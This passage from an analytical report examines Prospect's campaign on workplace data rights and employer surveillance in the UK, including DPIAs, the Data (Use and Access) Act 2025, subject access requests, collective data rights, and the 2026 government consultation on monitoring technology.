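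The government's argument about small firms is weak because Article 35 depends on risk, not size. A shop that only keeps payroll records will rarely need a DPIA, but software that tracks staff is just as intrusive in a small firm as in a large one. Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project made a similar point to the committee straight after Pakes and Towers, saying that DPIAs applied only to high-risk uses and so were not an undue burden. Existing law also limits duplication, since one assessment can cover several similar uses. The complaint about box-ticking is stronger. Prospect itself warned in 2020 that a DPIA "should not be a tick-box exercise", although it wanted to fix this by involving employees, whereas the government wanted to reduce the requirements.

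Labour left these changes out of its own Bill, and the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* did not amend Article 35. The article's official text, up to date to 16 July 2026, shows amendments only to paragraphs 4, 5, 6 and 10. All of them match *Amendments of the UK GDPR*, a schedule to the 2019 Brexit regulations, which mostly replaced references to EU bodies and procedures. According to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), updated in June 2026, all the Act's data protection provisions are in force, so no changes are waiting to take effect.

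Workers kept the DPIA protection that Pakes had asked MPs to retain, still qualified by "where appropriate". There is no evidence that his testimony was the reason. The assessment may matter more now than it did in 2023, because it takes place before the software is in use, while Articles 22A to 22D let an employer leave more decisions to software and offer a human review afterwards.

### Algorithmic impact assessments and what Prospect endorsed

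A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can cover discrimination and other harms, but only those that arise from an organisation's use of personal data. An algorithmic impact assessment covers the wider effects of an automated system, such as whether it makes work more intense, less secure or worse paid. British employers have no general legal duty to carry one out.

In November 2021 the APPG on the Future of Work proposed to create that duty through an Accountability for Algorithms Act. All-party parliamentary groups are informal and cannot legislate. This group's chairs included the Conservative MP David Davis and Labour's Clive Lewis and Lord Knight, and IFOW was its research partner. The Act would require companies and public bodies to assess any system with significant effects on work or workers, starting at the design stage. They would have to identify who might be affected, analyse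 the risks, act on what they found, and keep assessing the system while it was in use. Each assessment would examine equality and include some independent evaluation.

The group also wanted workers to have a right to a full explanation of such systems, including access to the assessment, and a right to be involved in their design and use. Unions would have a separate right to be consulted whenever an employer introduced high-risk AI. These rights would go well beyond Article 35, which does not require employers to share their DPIAs.

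Prospect's support for the Act needs stating carefully, because it backed an earlier version. In October 2020 Prospect (2020) welcomed an IFOW report calling for what the union called an "Algorithms Accountability Act". It had contributed to the report as part of IFOW's Equality Task Force. Its announcement picked out four proposals:

- a right to know about algorithms at work and a wider right to an explanation, which unions and other groups could also use
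- a right for workers to have a reasonable level of involvement in developing and applying these systems
- digital access for unions to members and potential members
- a statutory footing for union equality representatives, with rights to certain data

Mike Clancy, Prospect's general secretary, said the law urgently needed updating so that new technology did not become "a Trojan horse for old forms of discrimination". The announcement that quoted him did not mention impact assessments. The 2021 guide lists an "AI Accountability Act" among the union's demands of government and links to the 2020 announcement and the parliamentary group's website, but it does not describe what the Act should contain. The group's report quotes Pakes on board-level responsibility for harm and the need to involve unions, but neither quotation endorses the report's recommendations. Prospect therefore supported a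 new law on algorithms at work and welcomed a report that proposed those four rights, but there is no record of it endorsing the specific duty to make algorithmic impact assessments.

Prospect probably had no objection to an algorithmic impact assessment. In its 2020 guide, the union reports that it was working with IFOW on how to use equality impact assessments as part of a DPIA. In its 2021 guide, it suggests that technology agreements should provide for advance assessment of effects on equality, health and safety, quality of work and job satisfaction. This would cover most of what an algorithmic impact assessment would, but unions would have to negotiate it with one employer at a time.

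IFOW later tried to get the duty into the 2022–24 Bill by supporting Amendment 104A, which the Lords debated in March 2024. The amendment would have required employers making high-risk use of data for decisions about work to carry out an additional algorithmic impact assessment and take reasonable steps in response. Lord Bassam, a Labour peer, argued for it in a speech that IFOW reproduces. He wanted "high risk" to include significant effects on pay, contracts, health and access to work, which would have put something close to Pakes's definition into law. Employers would also have had to involve workers and their representatives and disclose at least a summary of the assessment.

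IFOW's account does not mention Prospect, and Pakes did not ask for such an assessment in his evidence ten months earlier. The Bill fell before the amendment could become law, and Labour, once in government, did not add the workplace assessment Bassam had argued for.

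## Workers' rights over the data their employers collect

An employer makes an impact assessment before it starts using a system. Prospect also wanted workers to have rights over the data that the system then collects. It had listed its demands in February 2020, in a news release, Prospect's *Union reveals that half of workers don't know what data their boss* (2020). They included rights for workers and their representatives:

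- to know why the employer collects data about them, how it stores the data and what it infers from it
- to check and challenge how the employer uses the data in decisions
- to have the employer consult them about changes, including new tools
- to bargain over the use of data through their union and write the results into contracts and collective agreements

These rights would give workers very different amounts of influence. An employer can tell staff what it records, hear their complaints, consult them and still do as it planned. In collective bargaining, the union can refuse to agree, and the employer may have to give something up to get a deal. Data protection law already gave workers rights to information but gave unions no right to bargain.

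### Consent to an employer and consent to a shop

Consent is one legal ground for using personal data. At the House of Commons hearing in May 2023, Chi Onwurah asked Pakes whether the Bill should ensure that workers could consent freely, or whether the unequal relationship with an employer would make that difficult. Pakes wanted "a higher bar". He said that people choose freely when they give a shop their details to hear about its latest products, but that the situation is fundamentally different when they work for the organisation that wants the data, whether as employees or as self-employed contractors.

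The distinction between consumers and workers is sound, because workers who refuse consent may fear for their jobs, whereas a shopper who refuses only misses a newsletter. The UK GDPR already requires consent to be freely given, and the ICO advises employers that they can rarely rely on it. In *Data intermediaries* (2025), a response to a government call for evidence, the TUC likewise doubted that employees could give "truly authentic consent" to their employer passing data to a commercial company.

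Stricter consent rules would do little on their own, because employers seldom need consent. They can usually argue that they need the data to perform the contract, meet a legal duty or pursue their legitimate interests. Pakes defended safety tracking as in "the legitimate interests of all of us". He told Onwurah that employers should first be open about the data and then negotiate over its use.

Prospect's current policy relies more on agreement. On Bectu's web page *AI and tech at work*, the union asks the government to ensure that workers agree to any data collection by their employer and own the data. Taken literally, this would let workers stop their employer from keeping payroll records on them. It also fits poorly with Pakes's argument, because asking for agreement does little for workers who cannot freely refuse. The demand makes more sense if a union can agree on the workers' behalf,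 but Prospect does not specify this.

### Safety tracking and performance reviews

Damian Collins compared workplace monitoring to the time-and-motion studies of the 1960s and asked whether Prospect objected to it in principle. It did not, and Pakes gave the example of GPS tracking, which the union accepted for locating a lone worker after an accident. Prospect opposed using the same data in performance reviews because it can also show that a worker spends a long time in one café at lunch, makes too few visits or drives too slowly between jobs.

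Data protection law already addresses part of this problem by requiring organisations to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. An employer that introduced trackers only for safety would therefore struggle to justify using them to score its drivers. The rule protects workers less if the employer announces both purposes at the start and argues that both are necessary.

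The 2025 Act added a list of new purposes that automatically count as compatible. The list includes detecting crime, and an employer that suspected timesheet fraud might try to rely on that. It does not include performance reviews.

A collective agreement can rule out a use of workers' data. *What do data rights do for workers?* (Dencik, Brand and Murphy, 2024) reports that Prospect and Unison reached an agreement with the Environment Agency on surveillance in engineers' vans, after members feared that managers would use it to follow their movements. Such agreements depend on employers keeping their word. *The Datafied Workplace and Trade Unions in the UK* (Brand, Dencik and Murphy, 2023) reports that officials from two other unions described assurances about vehicle trackers that turned out to be false.

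### What Prospect's surveys can show

Prospect's 2020 news release reported a survey of more than 7,500 workers, of whom 48% were not confident that they knew what data their employer collected and 34% were not confident that it would use the data appropriately. The respondents worked in specialist, technical and professional jobs (Pakes, 2020, *Why Big Data is becoming the front line in the battle*). The release doesn't say how Prospect recruited them, so the survey is weak evidence about the whole British workforce, even though the headline refers to "half of workers".

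The survey also measured workers' confidence, which can differ from what employers actually do. A worker whose employer logs every keystroke may feel fully informed, while one whose employer keeps only payroll records may have no idea what is on file. The 48% figure is still useful evidence for a right to know, because employers already had to explain their use of data and the explanation had evidently not worked for many respondents. The 34% figure shows distrust but does not show that any employer misused data.

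Pakes told MPs that about a third of members reported digital monitoring, but he did not name a survey. The figure closely matches an Opinium poll published in Prospect's *New protections needed to stop employer surveillance of remote workers* (2021), in which 32% of workers said their employer monitored them, up from 24% six months earlier. That poll covered workers in general, and Pakes (2021) had described the result as "a third of us" in *Whose data is it anyway?*. He may have had separate figures for members or applied the national figure to them. The same article suggests that the 500 surveillance products he mentioned to MPs came from a database published by Co-worker, a US organisation.

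Polls of this kind can miss a lot of monitoring because, as Pakes acknowledged in his LabourList article, they leave out workers who are unaware of it. They can also count workers who only suspect it. Mary Towers told the committee that about 60% of workers in the TUC's polling perceived some monitoring at their workplace, nearly twice Prospect's figure.

Newer surveys by the union are inconclusive. Prospect (2022) surveyed 376 tech workers, both members and non-members, and found that one in five were monitored. Only 11% were very sure what their employer collected and why. In Prospect's *Tech Workers Survey, Autumn 2025* (2025), 30% of just over 250 respondents agreed that their employer used digital tools to monitor activity or attendance. This does not establish a rise, because both samples were small and the second was mostly members. Prospect advised caution and noted that its respondents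 came disproportionately from larger firms.

Prospect's largest recent survey had 5,821 responses. The published summary, *Work, equality & employment rights* (2026), gives no figure for monitoring, but it reports that about 18% of respondents had experienced a lack of transparency from the use of AI at work and 22% had experienced unclear guidelines on when or how to use it.

### Subject access requests

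Workers can make a subject access request to find out what data their employer holds about them. Under existing law, an employer may refuse the request, or charge for it, if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The 2022–24 Bill would have changed this to "vexatious or excessive". Its examples of vexatious requests included those made in bad faith or intended to cause distress. An employer could also have considered its own resources and its relationship with the person asking.

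At the hearing, Towers, for the TUC, objected that the wording would give employers "very broad discretion" to refuse requests. She gave the example of a worker who makes several requests in a row, because each answer raises a new question, and is eventually refused. She also argued that workers might need such requests to find out whether an algorithm had discriminated against them.

The existing article already gives repetition as a reason for treating a request as excessive, and the Bill kept the word "excessive", so her example does not quite identify what was new. The bad-faith test was the greater danger. Workers often make these requests during a grievance or before a tribunal claim, when an employer may easily mistake a genuine attempt to get evidence for malice. Employers have a reasonable complaint, since searching years of emails can be expensive and some requests are mainly a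 way to put pressure on them, but the old test already let them refuse the clearest abuses.

Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project pointed out that subject access requests had helped drivers in litigation involving Uber and Ola to find out how the companies had treated them.

The 2025 Act kept the old test for refusing requests but made two smaller changes that help employers. A person is now entitled only to what the organisation can find through a "reasonable and proportionate search", and the organisation can pause the deadline while it waits for details it reasonably needs to identify what the person wants. The courts and the ICO had already accepted that searches had limits, so the Act mostly confirmed existing practice. A worker who asks for every email that mentions them may not get them all, but the employer cannot refuse the request just by calling it vexatious.

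### Collective access to data

Even a full answer to a subject access request gives a worker only their own data. Someone who receives their own productivity score cannot see whether women or part-time staff score lower on average, whereas the employer can compare everyone's scores. Towers put to the committee the TUC's proposals for collective representation and an equal right to data, which were meant to correct this imbalance by letting workers pool their data to look for discrimination or unequal pay.

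A Prospect official told Brand and colleagues in 2021 that the ICO did not address "groups of persons' data", and suggested that equality law might help where technology affected one group more than others. Prospect also lists "collective data rights at work" among its aims on its campaign page.

The union has since taken part in the TUC taskforce that drafted a model Bill on AI and employment, published in 2024, and Bectu's page calls on the government to implement that Bill "in full". According to the TUC, the Bill would let a union request the data about its members that an employer used, or proposed to use, for decisions made with AI. The employer would have two months to provide it, normally in anonymised form, and members could opt out. A request could cover data from up to 52 weeks earlier. If the employer refused, the union could go to an employment tribunal, where the employer would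 have to prove that providing the data was not reasonably practicable.

This is narrower than the equal right Towers described, because it covers only data connected with AI decisions. Anonymity might also be hard to preserve in a team of five, but in a workforce of several hundred, a union could check for patterns that individual requests would not reveal. The 2025 Act contains nothing like it, and the TUC called Labour's Bill "a missed opportunity" for that reason.

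### Can data rights change who decides?

Dencik and colleagues interviewed officials from 15 British unions, including Prospect, in 2021 and reviewed six union documents. The officials saw practical uses for data rights, but the researchers argue that these rights are fully meaningful only where workers have a wider say in running the workplace. Without that say, they argue, campaigning for data rights can distract unions from building workers' power and may even legitimise technology that workers find oppressive.

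One official said that a union that helps govern a system is "sort of sanctioning its use", yet may control it better from the inside. In a Prospect poll reported in Bectu's *Workers are not prepared for the future of working from home*, 32% of remote workers said they would be more comfortable with monitoring software if unions or worker representatives were involved in discussions about it. The article presents this as a reason to consult, but the finding could also be a warning that staff may become more relaxed about software that consultation has barely changed.

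The study's evidence for this danger is limited. The researchers chose unions partly through existing contacts and relied on what officials told them. They did not compare workplaces with stronger and weaker data rights, so the legitimising effect is plausible but unmeasured. They do cite research in which workers could better shape or resist new technology in countries, such as Germany, with strong unions and formal rights for workers to take part in management decisions.

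Prospect accepts much of the criticism. Its official told the researchers that the biggest challenge was Britain's lack of "labour dialogue or social partnership", and that collective agreements were the easiest way to resolve problems. The official also warned that unions had to be realistic about workplaces with no bargaining arrangements, where individual data rights may be all that workers have.

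Bargaining also has a legal weakness. An official from the Communication Workers Union complained that collective agreements were not legally binding, so employers could drop them when they no longer suited. In 2020, Prospect partly addressed this by demanding commitments on data in employees' own contracts, which workers can enforce. The criticism therefore applies less to Prospect's campaign than to one that relies on data protection law alone.

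### An employment Bill and the 2026 consultation

Pakes's preference for "an employment-type Bill" fits his statement in Prospect's 2022 announcement that employment rights needed updating to cover data use and monitoring. Unlike data protection law, employment law provides for recognised unions, elected representatives and tribunals that hear disputes about work. But data protection law covers people whatever their employment status, while many employment rights exclude the self-employed.

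Labour promised something close to what Pakes wanted. The party's plan for employment rights, as quoted in the TUC's *Make Work Pay* response, said that "at a minimum" employers would have to consult and negotiate on proposals for surveillance technology, with a view to agreement. They would do this with unions, or with elected staff representatives where there was no union. But Labour left this out of its Employment Rights Act 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* lists the work on it separately from the Act.

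The government opened a consultation on 8 July 2026, with the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026). It covers digital tools that employers use to collect or analyse information about workers or make decisions about them, whether or not they use AI. Ministers acknowledged how uncertain the scale is: estimates of monitoring ranged from 20% to 85%, and the document links to Prospect's 2022 survey alongside the lower figure. They asked for views on three options:

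| Option | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A. Statutory code of practice, with guidance | Set standards that tribunals could consider, and let them adjust compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignored the code | No duty to consult, and no claim for breaking the code alone |
| B. Duty to consult and negotiate | Require talks with unions or elected representatives, with a view to agreement | The employer could still go ahead without agreement |
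| C. Non-statutory guidance | Explain existing law and good practice | Voluntary |

Only Option B would deliver Labour's promise. Yet the government said it had no settled preference and might not intervene at all if the evidence did not show a clear problem.

Under Option B, an employer would have to negotiate before giving trackers to the lone workers in Pakes's example. The government also asked whether significant changes should require new talks. That requirement would cover a later decision to use the location data in performance reviews. Under Option A, a worker dismissed because of that data would have to win an unfair dismissal or discrimination claim before the code could affect the compensation.

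Option B has practical problems. Software often changes through small updates, and the government recognised that it might be unclear which ones required consultation. It also expected small firms to find the process burdensome, and said the duty would apply most easily to employees, so platform workers might not be covered.

Stephanie Lees, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *'Consult first' duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*, said employers would need clear examples of what triggered the duty. She also thought most employers introducing such technology would already carry out a DPIA. Her view is more optimistic than Towers's evidence that few employers knew much about the obligation.

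The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the government said it would publish a response after analysing the replies. The TUC replied on 28 September and cited Prospect's 2020 survey, in which more than 70% of respondents had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. Prospect's original announcement did not include this figure. There is no known reply from Prospect, but Option B closely resembles the union's 2020 demand for a duty on employers to consult on changes to how they use data.
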